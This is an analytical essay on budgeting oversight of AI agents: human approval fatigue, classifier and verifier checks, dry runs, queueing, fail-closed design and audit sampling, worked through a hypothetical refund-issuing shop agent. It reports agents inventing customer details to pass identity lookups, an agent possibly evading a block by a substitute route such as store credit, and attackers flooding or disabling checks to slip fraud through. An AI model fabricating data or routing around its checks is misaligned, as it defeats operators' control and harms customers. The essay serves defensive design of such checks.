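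The testers probably did worse in the study than developers would at work. Their test environment contained nothing of their own that a mistake could damage, and their pay may have depended on finishing the task. The commands were clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the classifier to catch than the ambiguous requests it misses in real use. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier. Willison found the case against constant prompts convincing but asked for independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

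The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest from the start. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study from November, still lists the decline over a session as a hypothesis for others to test.

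Data from real sessions suggests the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded them on the two scales described earlier, for harm and for how explicit the request was. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

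Users chose their own mode, however, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. That would raise manual approval's percentage even if both modes were equally safe. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode than under manual approval, auto mode's percentage would fall even if it were no safer.

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission prompts. The difference doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, since people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, such as preferring another approach. But with a plan, the user makes one decision about something they care about, whereas most permission prompts are about a harmless step. An operator could therefore request a single approval for a whole group of refunds, showing the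 total value and the list of cards, instead of asking about each refund.

Human review did much better in a smaller study. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a professional software background to supervise a simulated agent for a day of everyday tasks. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third set rules in advance that allowed, forbade or required approval for types of action such as spending money. Based on Yan's figures, the first group blocked about 60% of the excessive actions, the second about 54% and the third about 40%.

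Differences in test conditions explain much of the gap between 60% and 13.6%. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, which described actions in everyday terms. More than a third of those actions were excessive, so participants had a reason to keep reading. The shop's reviewer would find one harmful call in every 46 held, and Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones.

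Seeing fewer prompts didn't necessarily make people more careful. The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the group without rules, yet approved more of the excessive actions. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left most decisions for later. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, 133 did so because a participant approved them.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more calls to a person can make a system less safe. The share of harm that review prevents is the share of harmful calls that reach the reviewer multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer stops. For example, if a strict filter forwards few calls but includes 70% of the harmful ones, a fresh reviewer who stops 17% of those prevents about 12% of the harm. If the operator forwards everything, all the harmful calls reach the reviewer, but a tired reviewer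 who stops only 5% of them prevents 5% of the harm.

The shop's 434 held calls are well past the point where the testers' refusals had fallen to 5%. The shop could divide the calls among nine people, so nobody reviews more than about 50. It could also add known mistakes to each reviewer's queue, as long as the software never executes them, and measure how many the reviewer catches. This would show whether reviewers are still paying attention, and adding mistakes often might help keep them alert.

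The wording of the approval prompt also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, they approved a prompt that showed the command but not its effect. Each held refund should therefore come with a dry-run result, such as "This sends £240 to a card added today; the customer paid £40 with another card." Dry runs for the 434 refunds held each day would use less than half a percent of the daily limit.

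Turning past approvals into permanent permission is also risky. Practitioners' accounts in *Let the Agent Do It?* suggest that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than trust. A rule that allows any call a person has approved ten times might exempt a call from every later check even if the person never reviewed it carefully.

### After a block

When a check blocks a call, the customer's request is still unresolved, so the operator needs to know what the agent does next. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence and is the source of the 94% figure in the survey by Dantas and colleagues. The experiment covered 2,970 simulated conversations in airline and retail customer service, using two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Each model worked in three ways: alone, with planning and a general verifier, and with planning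 and a verifier that also had the company's rules. When the verifier rejected a call, the agent received the reason and could revise the call.

In one example, a customer asked for a full refund on a cheap airline ticket, claiming to have bought it ten hours earlier. The agent was about to issue the refund when the verifier rejected it, because the booking record was more than 24 hours old. The agent explained the policy, kept to it when the customer insisted, and transferred the conversation to a person. This counts as a success on the benchmark, and it is what an operator would want.

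Such recoveries were uncommon. Sah and colleagues report that recovery rates after a block ranged from 21% in simpler tasks to nearly zero in complex retail tasks. Safe success (completing a task correctly and within the rules) stayed below 5% in most settings. The designs with a verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as the agent alone.

These figures don't show that the verifier caused the failures. Safe success was already between zero and 2.6% without it. The task success rate, which includes successes that broke a rule, was 21.3% for conversations with neither a rejection nor a tool error, 18.7% for those with only a rejection, and 7.7% for those with both. Harder tasks may cause more rejections and more tool errors. For GPT-OSS-20B, the zero recovery rate after safety rejections in retail is based on only three cases.

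The verifier could also miss invented customer details, because its instructions were to always approve tools that look up a customer. The agent needs these tools to identify the customer. In one conversation without a verifier, a customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted it. A verifier with these instructions would have approved the same lookup. Invented details of this kind appeared in 93.7% of all retail conversations with GPT-OSS-20B.

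Sah and colleagues propose preventing this with a fixed rule that rejects any identifier that hasn't appeared earlier in the session. In the shop, the order number in a refund call would have to match one from the customer's message or an earlier lookup. Software can check this almost instantly, without judging anyone's intent.

Some of these results probably won't carry over to stronger models. Both models in the experiment were weak at the tasks even when nothing blocked them, and a more capable agent should more often ask for missing details instead of inventing them. Anthropic reports that Claude usually finds another way to continue after a false alarm, but it gives no rate. The agent in Wu and colleagues' experiments, a 2026 model called GLM-5.3-Flash, also received a reason after each block and could try again. On the larger of their two benchmarks, the share of tasks it completed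 or declined without harm was about the same as with no approval step. Neither source tests refunds or other work in which the agent may need information that only the customer has.

The overhead depends more on the design than on the model's ability. In the experiment by Sah and colleagues, a planner and a verifier ran at every turn, even when the agent was only greeting the customer, so planning accounts for part of the 2.0–2.8× overhead. A cascade that checks only state-changing calls, and settles most of them with rules or a one-word verdict, would add much less.

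A stronger agent may also be better at getting around a block. Auto mode instructs the agent to look for a safer route and not to evade the decision. If the classifier blocks three calls in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode hands control to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. This limit stops an agent that is blocked repeatedly, but not one that gets around the block on its second attempt.

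The shop should therefore record what the agent does after each block. If a check stops a refund to a new card, the agent might offer to refund the original card, transfer the customer to a person, or issue store credit for the same amount. If a thief controls the account, the first two do little harm, but store credit gives the thief most of the value the check was meant to protect.

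## Dividing a fixed budget of checks

The hypothetical service can dry-run 100,000 of its 1,000,000 state-changing calls a day. Its operator needs a way to compare the value of different dry runs and a plan for busy hours, when calls arrive faster than the machines can dry-run them.

### When a dry run is worth its cost

A dry run avoids a loss only if the call is harmful and the dry run catches it. Let p be the chance that the call is harmful, d the share of harmful calls that the dry run catches, and L the loss from a harmful call. On average, the dry run avoids p × d × L. It costs c in computing and delay. It may also block a harmless call, with probability f, and each such block costs F in retries, staff time and annoyed customers. The dry run pays when

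p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × F.

In the service, a dry run catches 80% of harmful calls, so the left side is:

| Type of call | Calls a day | p × d × L (units) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Novel, irreversible | 5,000 | 0.16 |
| Familiar, irreversible | 95,000 | 0.008 |
| Novel, reversible | 45,000 | 0.0016 |
| Familiar, reversible | 855,000 | 0.00008 |

Suppose a dry run costs 0.0005 units and wrongly blocks one harmless call in 100, with each wrong block costing 0.05 units. The right side is then about 0.001 units, so a dry run is worthwhile for every type of call except familiar reversible ones. If a wrong block cost four times as much, dry runs of novel reversible calls wouldn't be worthwhile even if the computing were free.

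### Ranking calls by value per second

At the lower cost, 145,000 calls a day pass this test, but the service has only 100,000 dry runs. The operator should therefore rank calls by the expected loss avoided per second of checking,

p × d × L / t,

where t is the length of the check, and work down the list until the time runs out. (If wrong blocks are costly, the operator should subtract their expected cost before dividing by t.) No other choice avoids more loss, because moving a second of checking from a higher-ranked call to a lower-ranked one can only reduce the total. This holds as long as each check is small compared with the budget, and 3 seconds out of 300,000 is small.

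Dividing by time matters when some checks take longer than others. If rehearsing a price change takes 30 seconds because the shop has to copy a large catalogue, and rehearsing a refund takes 3, the price change must have ten times the refund's expected loss to rank equally.

The differences between kinds of check can be much larger. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed safety checks for robots controlled by language models. Checks using one specially trained model took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per simulated task, and three designs that relied on a general language model for reasoning or debate took 7.6 to 22.8 seconds.

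Suppose an inline check takes 0.3 seconds and catches 40% of harmful calls. On a familiar irreversible call it avoids 0.004 units, or 0.013 per second, compared with 0.0027 per second for the dry run. So the inline check should come first, even though it catches half as many harmful calls. The dry run should then be ranked by how much more it avoids once the inline check is in place. That is 0.0048 units if the two checks miss harmful calls independently, and less if they tend to catch the same calls.

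Because an operator can't sort a day's calls before they arrive, it can set a threshold for value per second of checking and check every call that exceeds it. In the service, any threshold between 0.00053 and 0.0027 units per second selects only the irreversible calls, and all of them. If the budget is running out too early in the day, the operator raises the threshold.

Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, use a price in the same way to choose between checks for the steps of an AI workflow. They score each check as

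accuracy gain − λ × cost,

where a higher λ favours cheaper checks. To decide which steps to check, they introduced faults into more than 100 workflows and recorded how far each fault changed the final answer. Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by those in the first step. Later steps often corrected faults in the middle. For the same budget, checking steps in order of this damage gave more accurate results than checking random or evenly spaced steps.

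Coding agents benefit similarly from selective checks. In a preliminary study in *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), an agent solved 76.6% of programming tasks when a second model compared alternative actions at 4% of the agent's steps, and 76.0% when the second model did so at every step. Selective checking cost 1.29 times as much as running the agent without these comparisons, while checking every step cost 2.32 times as much.

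Both studies measure correct answers rather than prevented harm, which matters when deciding where to check. A later step can fix a wrong calculation made midway through a workflow, but it can't recall a refund that has already reached the wrong card.

Telling the agent its remaining budget and letting it decide when to use a dry run might be simpler, but the agent would then be setting its own level of supervision. The overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues measured would lead it to skip checks it needs. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) let agents manage a budget for web research rather than for checks. An agent that received a running count and a limit of 10 calls per tool answered 12.8% of difficult questions correctly. The agent answered 12.6% correctly without the count and with a limit of 100, and cost 46% more.

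### Three plans for 100,000 dry runs

If the service rehearses a random tenth of the calls, it catches 80% of the harm in that tenth and avoids 0.1 × 0.8 × 2,125.5, or about 170 units of harm.

It could instead do a dry run of all 50,000 novel calls, which would avoid 0.8 × 1,090 = 872 units. The other 50,000 dry runs would cover a random 5.3% of the 950,000 familiar calls and avoid about 44 more, for a total of 916.

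Ranking by expected loss puts the 5,000 novel irreversible calls first and the 95,000 familiar irreversible calls next, which uses exactly 100,000 dry runs. This avoids 0.8 × (1,000 + 950) = 1,560 units. All reversible calls, including the novel ones, execute without a dry run.

| Plan | Harmful calls caught | Loss avoided | Loss remaining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random choice | 15.6 | 170 | 1,955 |
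| All novel calls, then random familiar ones | 84 | 916 | 1,210 |
| Highest expected loss first | 15.6 | 1,560 | 566 |

Ranking by expected loss catches no more harmful calls than random choice, but each one would have caused 100 units of loss. The novelty-first plan catches more than five times as many harmful calls but prevents 644 fewer units of loss, so an operator who judged the plans by incidents caught would choose the wrong one.

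Of the 566 units that remain under the best plan, 390 come from irreversible calls that the dry run rehearses but wrongly passes. Raising the dry run's catch rate from 80% to 90% would avoid 195 units. Rehearsing the other 900,000 calls would avoid only 140 and require ten times as many machines. At this point the operator would do better to improve the dry run than to buy more machines.

### What a novelty detector is worth

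With 100,000 dry runs, the service can rehearse all 100,000 irreversible calls, so it doesn't need to identify which of them are novel. With 50,000, it could rehearse only half of them, even if it used every dry run on irreversible calls.

Without a novelty detector, the service rehearses a random half of these calls and avoids 0.5 × 0.8 × 1,950 = 780 units. With a perfect detector, it first rehearses all 5,000 novel calls, avoiding 800 units, and then 45,000 of the 95,000 familiar ones, avoiding another 360. The total is 1,160 units.

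A more realistic detector might find 60% of the novel calls and wrongly flag 2% of the familiar ones:

1. It flags 3,000 novel calls. Rehearsing them avoids 0.8 × 600 = 480 units.
2. It wrongly flags 1,900 familiar calls. Rehearsing them avoids 0.8 × 19 = 15 units.
3. This leaves 45,100 dry runs for the 95,100 unflagged calls, or 47.4% of them. Those calls carry an expected loss of 1,331 units, so random choice among them avoids 0.474 × 0.8 × 1,331 = 505 units.

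The total is 1,000 units, or 58% of the improvement that a perfect detector would bring.

Wrong flags do little damage here, because each one only moves a dry run from one irreversible call to another. A looser detector that found the same 60% of novel calls but flagged 20% of familiar ones would still avoid 965 units. A stricter one that flagged only 2% of familiar calls but found 40% of novel ones would avoid 923. So the operator should set a loose threshold for novelty, as long as the flagged calls fit within the budget.

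### If the probabilities are wrong or harms arrive together

These results assume that the operator knows the probability of harm. The ranking in the example would stay the same despite fairly large errors in that probability, since novel reversible calls would rank above familiar irreversible ones only if more than one in 100 were harmful, five times the assumed rate. The ranking is more sensitive to mistakes in the risk tiers. The 5,000 irreversible calls mislabelled as reversible in the earlier example would no longer be guaranteed a dry run, which would lose up to 78 units a day.

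There is no reliable estimate of the probability that a new kind of call will cause harm. The operator could use a cautious upper limit, such as the rule of three's 3/n after n clean checks. After 100 clean checks of a new reversible kind, the limit is 3%, so a dry run is worth 0.024 units and ranks ahead of familiar irreversible calls. After 1,000 clean checks, its value falls to 0.0024 units and it ranks behind them. This agrees with the probation schedule, which checks new kinds heavily at first, whereas a ranking by average harm rates would never check a reversible kind.

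The calculation also treats each harm as independent. In the product recall, 2,000 customers send the same unfamiliar request. Suppose each wrong response causes a loss of 1 unit, and there is a 1 in 500 chance that the agent misreads all 2,000 requests. The expected loss is 4 units, the same as for 2,000 independent calls. But the first dry run avoids an expected loss of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 units if the shop stops the remaining responses when it finds the mistake. If the harms were independent, it would take 2,000 dry runs to avoid that much.

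Later dry runs of the same request add much less. The second would probably catch only a few of the 20% that the first missed, because a fault that hid a mistake once is likely to hide it again.

The operator could therefore set aside 5,000 dry runs for the first calls of new reversible kinds. If harms were independent, this would lose 32 of the 1,560 units, or 2%. It would make up for that loss if ten groups of requests like the recall arrived each day.

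### Waiting for a dry run

A daily limit on dry runs doesn't guarantee that a sandbox (an isolated environment for dry runs) is free when a call arrives. Each dry run occupies a sandbox for 3 seconds on average, so the 100,000 dry runs a day keep an average of 300,000/86,400 = 3.47 sandboxes busy. Four would be enough if calls arrived evenly, but several often arrive together and have to queue.

The Erlang C formula, which comes from A. K. Erlang's work on telephone exchanges, estimates the wait. With m sandboxes and an average of a in use, the chance that a call has to wait is

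P = X / (X + Σ aᵏ/k!), where X = (aᵐ/m!) × m/(m − a)

and the sum runs from k = 0 to m − 1. If a dry run takes s seconds on average, the mean wait is

P × s / (m − a).

With four sandboxes, P is 0.72 and the mean wait is 0.72 × 3/0.53, or about 4.1 seconds. A fifth sandbox reduces P to 0.37 and the wait to 0.7 seconds. At 1.5 times the average load, the dry runs need 5.2 sandboxes, so five can't keep up.

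| Load | Sandboxes | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average | 4 | 72% | 4.1 seconds |
| Average | 5 | 37% | 0.7 seconds |
| 1.5 times average | 5 | Eventually every call | Keeps growing |
| 1.5 times average | 6 | 66% | 2.5 seconds |
| 1.5 times average | 7 | 38% | 0.6 seconds |

The formula assumes that calls arrive at random and that dry runs vary widely in length. If every dry run took exactly 3 seconds, the waits would be roughly half as long. The waits would be longer if one event prompted many customers to write at once.

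The operator needs seven sandboxes to keep the wait under a second at the peak, but they would be idle half the time on average. Prioritizing some calls is cheaper than adding sandboxes. With four sandboxes at average load, moving novel irreversible calls to the front of the queue cuts their mean wait from 4.1 seconds to 0.6. The familiar calls behind them wait 4.3 seconds instead of 4.1, because only one call in twenty jumps ahead.

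Repeated dry runs can also overload a system that is nearly full. If 10% of dry runs have to be done twice, the mean wait with four sandboxes rises from 4.1 to 15 seconds. One cause of repeats is a recheck that compares version numbers, because it rejects an action even when the change was harmless. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and Yao, 2026) describes a recheck that tests only the facts that matter, so a failed validation would stop the release of a data snapshot but an audit note would not. For a refund, the recheck should test whether the shop has already paid, rather than whether anything about the order has changed.

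### When calls arrive faster than the checks

Suppose the service has five sandboxes and the load stays at 1.5 times the average for an hour. In that time 6,250 irreversible calls arrive and the sandboxes can rehearse 6,000, so 250 are left over.

The service can let calls queue. By the end of the hour, a new call waits about two and a half minutes, and after four such hours it would wait ten minutes. Once the load returns to average, an hour's backlog clears in about eight minutes. Queueing suits short peaks, but in a long queue the agent's information gets older and some customers resend the request.

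The service can instead refuse the excess calls, give them a weaker check or let them through. These choices lead to different losses from the 250 calls. The weaker check here is the inline check that catches 40% of harmful calls:

| Response | Expected loss if familiar | Expected loss if novel | Other cost |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Queue for a dry run | 0.5 | 10 | Growing delays |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 250 customers without a refund, nearly all of them entitled to one |
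| Use the inline check | 1.5 | 30 | A few wrong blocks |
| Let through | 2.5 | 50 | None |

Letting 250 familiar calls through adds 2 units to the expected loss, which may be acceptable if it avoids a long queue. Letting 250 novel calls through adds 40 units. If the operator puts novel calls at the front of the queue, all the excess calls will be familiar, and the operator can give those the weaker check.

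Large websites use a similar technique. Google's *Handling Overload* recommends serving degraded responses that are less accurate but easier to compute, such as results from a search of only part of the data. Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation* defines the technique to include returning to full function when the load becomes manageable again. For safety checks, the operator also has to record which calls got the weaker check, because nobody notices a missing dry run the way a user may notice poor search results.

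An attacker can exploit any fixed response to overload. If the service lets calls through when it is overloaded, the attacker can send thousands of harmless requests and hide a fraudulent refund among them. If it refuses calls instead, the same flood of requests stops everyone's refunds. Limiting the dry runs each customer can trigger per hour reduces both risks, but is less effective against an attacker with many accounts.

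### When the check itself fails

The operator also has to decide whether an action can proceed when its check crashes or gives no answer. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) calls a system fail-closed if it denies an action when enforcement breaks down, and fail-open if it permits the action. The paper adds that such an action should be recorded as unevaluated, neither compliant nor in violation. If the shop counted refunds that ran during an outage as clean, it would shorten their probation without evidence that they were harmless.

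*PolicyGuard* (2026) checks prompts to coding agents for confidential data and fails closed, meaning that it blocks a prompt if its classifier returns an error, gives an unrecognisable answer or exceeds a time limit (10 seconds by default). The paper's reason is that a leak is irreversible, whereas a false alarm only inconveniences a developer.

A time limit refuses more calls when the checks are busier. If the service refused every call that had waited 10 seconds for a sandbox, it would refuse about 1,800 calls a day at average load with four sandboxes, and about 70 with five. An operator who combines a fail-closed rule with too little capacity will turn away a lot of ordinary work and may be tempted to switch the check off.

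*The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), a proposed design for supervising AI systems, bases the response to a check that takes too long on the risk of the action. High-risk actions stop and get priority for review. Lower-risk actions may go ahead, but the system must log them and alert someone. After repeated timeouts, a circuit breaker puts the whole system into a restricted mode so that calls don't pile up behind a failing check.

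A ten-minute failure of all the sandboxes shows why the tiers matter. About 6,900 state-changing calls arrive during the failure. The 6,250 reversible ones wouldn't have had a dry run anyway, so they can continue. Without dry runs, the 694 irreversible ones have a combined expected loss of 13.5 units. Holding only the 35 or so that are also novel prevents about half of that loss. Holding the other 660 prevents the rest but delays nineteen times as many customers. For an outage this short, the shop could reasonably hold all 694.

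Failing closed can be dangerous if stopping is harmful. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, rejects ordinary actions when a check fails but authorises a small set of emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force and asking for human help. It also warns against running the model's raw command when the checking program crashes, which can happen by accident if the check is an optional step in the software. Similarly, the shop's agent could still be allowed to pass a customer to a person when a check fails.

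An attacker may also cause the failure. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) describes a system that halts its agents when they lose contact with a central authority for too long. The paper acknowledges that someone who can keep the network down can therefore stop every agent in the area. It recommends several independent routes to the authority, which make an outage less likely, but the agents must still either stop or continue when one occurs.

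Anthropic's auto mode also fails closed in unattended runs by ending the process after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

At the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured on its employees' work, an agent making only harmless calls would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 classifier decisions. If false alarms were independent, the chance of any three calls in a row all being blocked by mistake would be about one in 16 million. In practice an agent often retries something similar, so one misunderstanding can easily cause all three blocks. The three-block limit therefore catches an agent that is stuck or persistent. The 20-block limit also catches problems that develop more slowly, but it will sometimes end a very long session that was going well.

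According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, manual approval is the fallback when auto mode is unavailable at the start of a session, for example because Anthropic has temporarily turned it off on its servers. Manual approval is less cautious than it seems, because Anthropic's testers stopped so few dangerous commands. It also doesn't scale. If the shop's inline check failed for an hour, people would have to review more than 40,000 calls.

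### Running ahead of the check

The agent can sometimes continue with later steps while a check runs, then discard them if the check finds a problem. Computer processors use a similar technique, called speculative execution, when they run instructions before establishing that the program needs them.

In the system by Ro and colleagues, the next steps of a workflow start while a verifier checks the previous one. If the verifier changes the result significantly, the system returns to that step and repeats what followed. On three sets of tasks, this reduced the average time to finish all steps by 51% to 63%, and the time until every result was verified by 22% to 49%. The user can safely act on the output only after every result is verified, so the smaller reductions matter more for preventing harm.

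If an agent keeps working while a check runs, the expected waste is the chance that the check overturns the step multiplied by the amount of work done in the meantime. If checks overturn 0.4% of calls and the agent gets two steps ahead, it wastes less than 1% of a step per check on average. For some verifiers of tool use in *Sherlock*, however, the verified output matched the original only 10% to 13% of the time, so running ahead would waste most of the work.

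Another way to save time is to guess what the agent will do next. *Speculative Actions*, by Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, pairs a slow, authoritative model with a fast one. While the slow model or a tool is working, the fast model predicts the result, and the system starts the next step based on that prediction. If the prediction is right, that step is already under way. Otherwise the system discards the step and continues normally, so the outcome should be the same as without guessing.

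In chess games between two copies of GPT-5, three guesses per move included the right move 54.7% of the time and reduced total time by 19.5%. On simulated retail conversations, the fast models correctly predicted 22% to 38% of the tool calls. The models needed 2 to 3 seconds, while a customer takes about 30 seconds to type a message, so the agent could often have the results ready before the customer sent it.

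There is a limit to what this can save. If guesses are right with probability q, and the real and predicted steps take 1/β and 1/α seconds on average, the share of time saved over a long task is

q/(1 + q) × α/(α + β).

Guessing one step ahead lets at most two steps run at once, so even perfect, instant guesses would save only half the time. At the accuracy in the chess games, instant guesses would save 35%. Guessing several steps ahead raises the limit, but a wrong guess then wastes more work. Extra guesses also use more tokens. Ye and colleagues got the best results by continuing only with guesses that a predictor rated more than 50% likely to be right. This used fewer extra tokens than always making one guess and saved more time than always making two.

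All this depends on being able to discard a wrong guess with no lasting effects. Ye and colleagues assume that the steps started early have no outside effects or that someone can reverse them. If the system sends a refund based on a wrong guess, for example, the money has already gone out by the time the system detects the mistake.

High confidence doesn't make an irreversible guess safe. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SPECMEM*, predict an agent's next call from similar past calls. They simulated streams of 400 calls, 45% of them to tools with irreversible effects, and gave each wrong irreversible execution a severity from 1 to 10:

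| Rule for running a predicted call early | Wrong irreversible executions | Total severity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Run every prediction | 124 | 800 |
| Run irreversible calls only if similarity exceeds 0.7 | 40 | 255 |
| Never run irreversible calls early | 0 | 0 |

The rule itself guarantees the zeros, so the useful result is its effect on correct predictions. It delayed about 41 correct irreversible predictions per stream and kept all of the roughly 214 safe ones. A request to refund one order can look almost identical to an earlier request to refund another. In separate replays of benchmark tasks, some wrong predictions had a similarity as high as 0.9995, and a threshold of 0.9 would still have run 33% to 60% of the wrong ones.

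The rule depends on correct labels for each tool. Song and colleagues also warn against labelling a tool safe just because repeating a call has no further effect. Deleting a file twice has the same result as deleting it once, but deleting the wrong file is still a loss.

*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to some calls that change files. The system runs predicted actions in copies of a coding project and publishes the results in the original order. Before publishing, it checks that the agent requested the action, that the files the action read haven't changed, that the result is valid and that the changes still apply. Tasks ran 1.31 times as fast on one benchmark and 1.35 times as fast on another. In 4,010 audited decisions, the system never wrongly accepted a result. If the decisions were independent, that supports an error rate below about one in 1,300, by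 the rule of three.

Calls run only when their turn comes if they restart a service, make a final submission, have irreversible effects, or have dependencies that the system can't trace. Yu and colleagues also found that running ahead is worthwhile only if a tool takes more than about 1 to 12 seconds, depending on how the system makes the copy, so it wouldn't be worthwhile for a quick order lookup.

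Even read-only calls can disclose information. *Ghost Tool Calls* (2026) points out that the system may abandon a speculative call after sending it, and that restoring the task's state doesn't resolve the privacy problem. If the shop's software predicts that a customer wants a delivery and sends her address to a courier for a quote, the courier has the address even if she only wanted a refund.

The shop can do the dry run for a refund early, while the customer is still typing. Software predicts the refund call and rehearses it in a sandbox. If the customer then asks for exactly that refund, the preview is ready. The shop doesn't send the payment until the customer makes the request, so a wrong guess uses 3 seconds of sandbox time but sends no money.

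The shop can also reply to the customer before it sends the payment. The agent says that it has submitted the refund, and the software holds the payment until the dry run finishes. Since a card refund often takes days to arrive, a few more seconds make no difference. Until the check passes, the agent must not say that the shop has sent the money, and it can't take any step that depends on the payment.

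Early dry runs compete with other checks for the same machines. Five sandboxes have enough idle time for about 44,000 more dry runs a day. If a third of the guesses were right, as in the best retail results, the shop could have previews ready for nearly 15,000 refunds. Using that time to check novel reversible calls would avoid about 70 units of loss, so early dry runs are the better use only if the quicker replies are worth at least that much to the shop.

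## Checking a sample of live calls

Under the best plan for the invented service, the agent makes 900,000 reversible calls a day without a dry run. Software can compare each one with other records afterwards, for example by matching each store credit to an order. Deciding whether the agent did what the customer wanted takes judgement, and a person who spends half a minute on each call can inspect about 900 in a working day, or 0.1% of these calls.

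Checking a sample comes too late to prevent harm from the inspected calls, but it helps estimate how often calls go wrong and stop recurring faults.

### How long a repeated fault lasts

Suppose software picks a share s of live calls at random, and inspectors recognise a share d of the faulty calls they see. Each faulty call then has a chance s × d of revealing the fault, so the average number that run before the operator catches one, counting that one, is

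1/(s × d).

If an operator checks 1% of calls and detects the fault in 80% of the faulty calls checked, it takes an average of 125 faulty calls to catch the fault. Half the time the operator catches it within 87 faulty calls, but one time in 20 it takes more than 373.

More faulty calls run while the sampled call waits for inspection and while people respond. If r faulty calls arrive per minute and it takes T minutes from the sampled call until the agent stops, the total is about

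1/(s × d) + r × T.

The product recall brings about 33 identical requests a minute, so with a 30-minute delay, about 1,000 more wrong refunds follow the first 125. Sampling ten times as many calls would reduce the total from 1,125 to about 1,010, whereas cutting the delay to five minutes would reduce it to about 290. The shop could cut the delay that much by having software pause a kind of call as soon as an inspector marks one wrong.

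Sampling suits frequent reversible faults much better than rare irreversible ones. At the same 1% and 80%, and leaving out the response time:

| Fault | Faulty calls a day | Loss from each | Average time to the first catch | Loss by then |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Frequent, reversible | 2,000 | 1 | 1.5 hours | 125 |
| Rare, irreversible | 1 | 100 | 125 days | 12,500 |

Once the operator has found the frequent fault, it can search the records for similar calls and undo many of them. It can't recover the losses from the irreversible fault. Even if the operator inspected every irreversible call afterwards, an average of 1.25 harmful ones would run before it caught one, causing a loss of 125 units. For this fault, a check before the call is worth more than one afterwards, even if it is no more accurate.

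The formula assumes that inspectors have the same independent chance of recognising each faulty call. But a detection rate of 80% could mean that they always recognise four kinds of fault and never recognise a fifth. They would then catch each of the four after an average of 100 faulty calls, and the fifth would continue until a customer complained. The detection rate may also be low because faults are rare. An inspector who checks 855 calls a day, one in 10,000 of them harmful, sees a harmful call about every 12 days. Planting known mistakes in the sample, as in the queues for human approval, shows how many the inspectors catch.

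### Estimating the failure rate

Suppose the service samples 0.1% of its 855,000 familiar reversible calls, or 855 a day, and inspectors find two failures in a day's sample. Each sampled call represents 1,000 calls, so the estimate is 2,000 failures a day, with a 95% range of roughly 240 to 7,200. If the day's calls included fewer than 240 failures, the chance of sampling two or more would be below 2.5%. The same is true of sampling two or fewer if the calls included more than 7,200. If inspectors recognise only 80% of failures, the estimate rises to 2,500 and the range to about 300 to 9,000.

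At the example's assumed rate of 85.5 harmful calls of this type a day, a sample would contain two or more on only about one day in 290. The operator should therefore conclude that something has changed, even though it can't yet tell whether the problem is three times or eighty times as bad as expected.

A clean sample is much less informative. By the rule of three, 855 clean checks are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.35%, or 3,000 failures a day. At the assumed harm rate of one failure in 10,000 calls, more than nine in ten samples of this size would be clean. The operator needs to find roughly 16 failures to estimate their number to within about 50% either way. At the assumed rate, that takes about 160,000 checks, or about six months at 855 a day.

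The better the agent, the harder it is to learn about its remaining failures. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) shows that the number of random audits needed to estimate a property of a system's failures grows in proportion to

log(1/δ) / (ε² × f),

where f is the failure rate, ε the acceptable error and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Halving the failure rate therefore doubles the number of audits. An operator who cuts the sampling rate because the agent has improved will know even less about the faults that remain.

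### Sampling some calls more than others

The operator will usually want to inspect a larger share of novel calls than of familiar ones. It can still estimate the total if it weights each failure by the inverse of its sampling rate. A failure from a group sampled at 2% stands for 50 failures, and one from a group sampled at 0.1% stands for 1,000. Over 30 days, the results might be:

| Group | Calls | Sampling rate | Inspected | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures |
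|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Novel, reversible | 1,350,000 | 2% | 27,000 | 54 | 50 | 2,700 |
| Familiar, reversible | 25,650,000 | 0.1% | 25,650 | 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| All | 27,000,000 | | 52,650 | 57 | | 5,700 |

Without the weights, the operator would apply the overall rate of 57 in 52,650 to all 27 million calls and get about 29,000 failures, five times too many. Sampling rates change, so software should record each call along with the sampling rate that applied when it ran.

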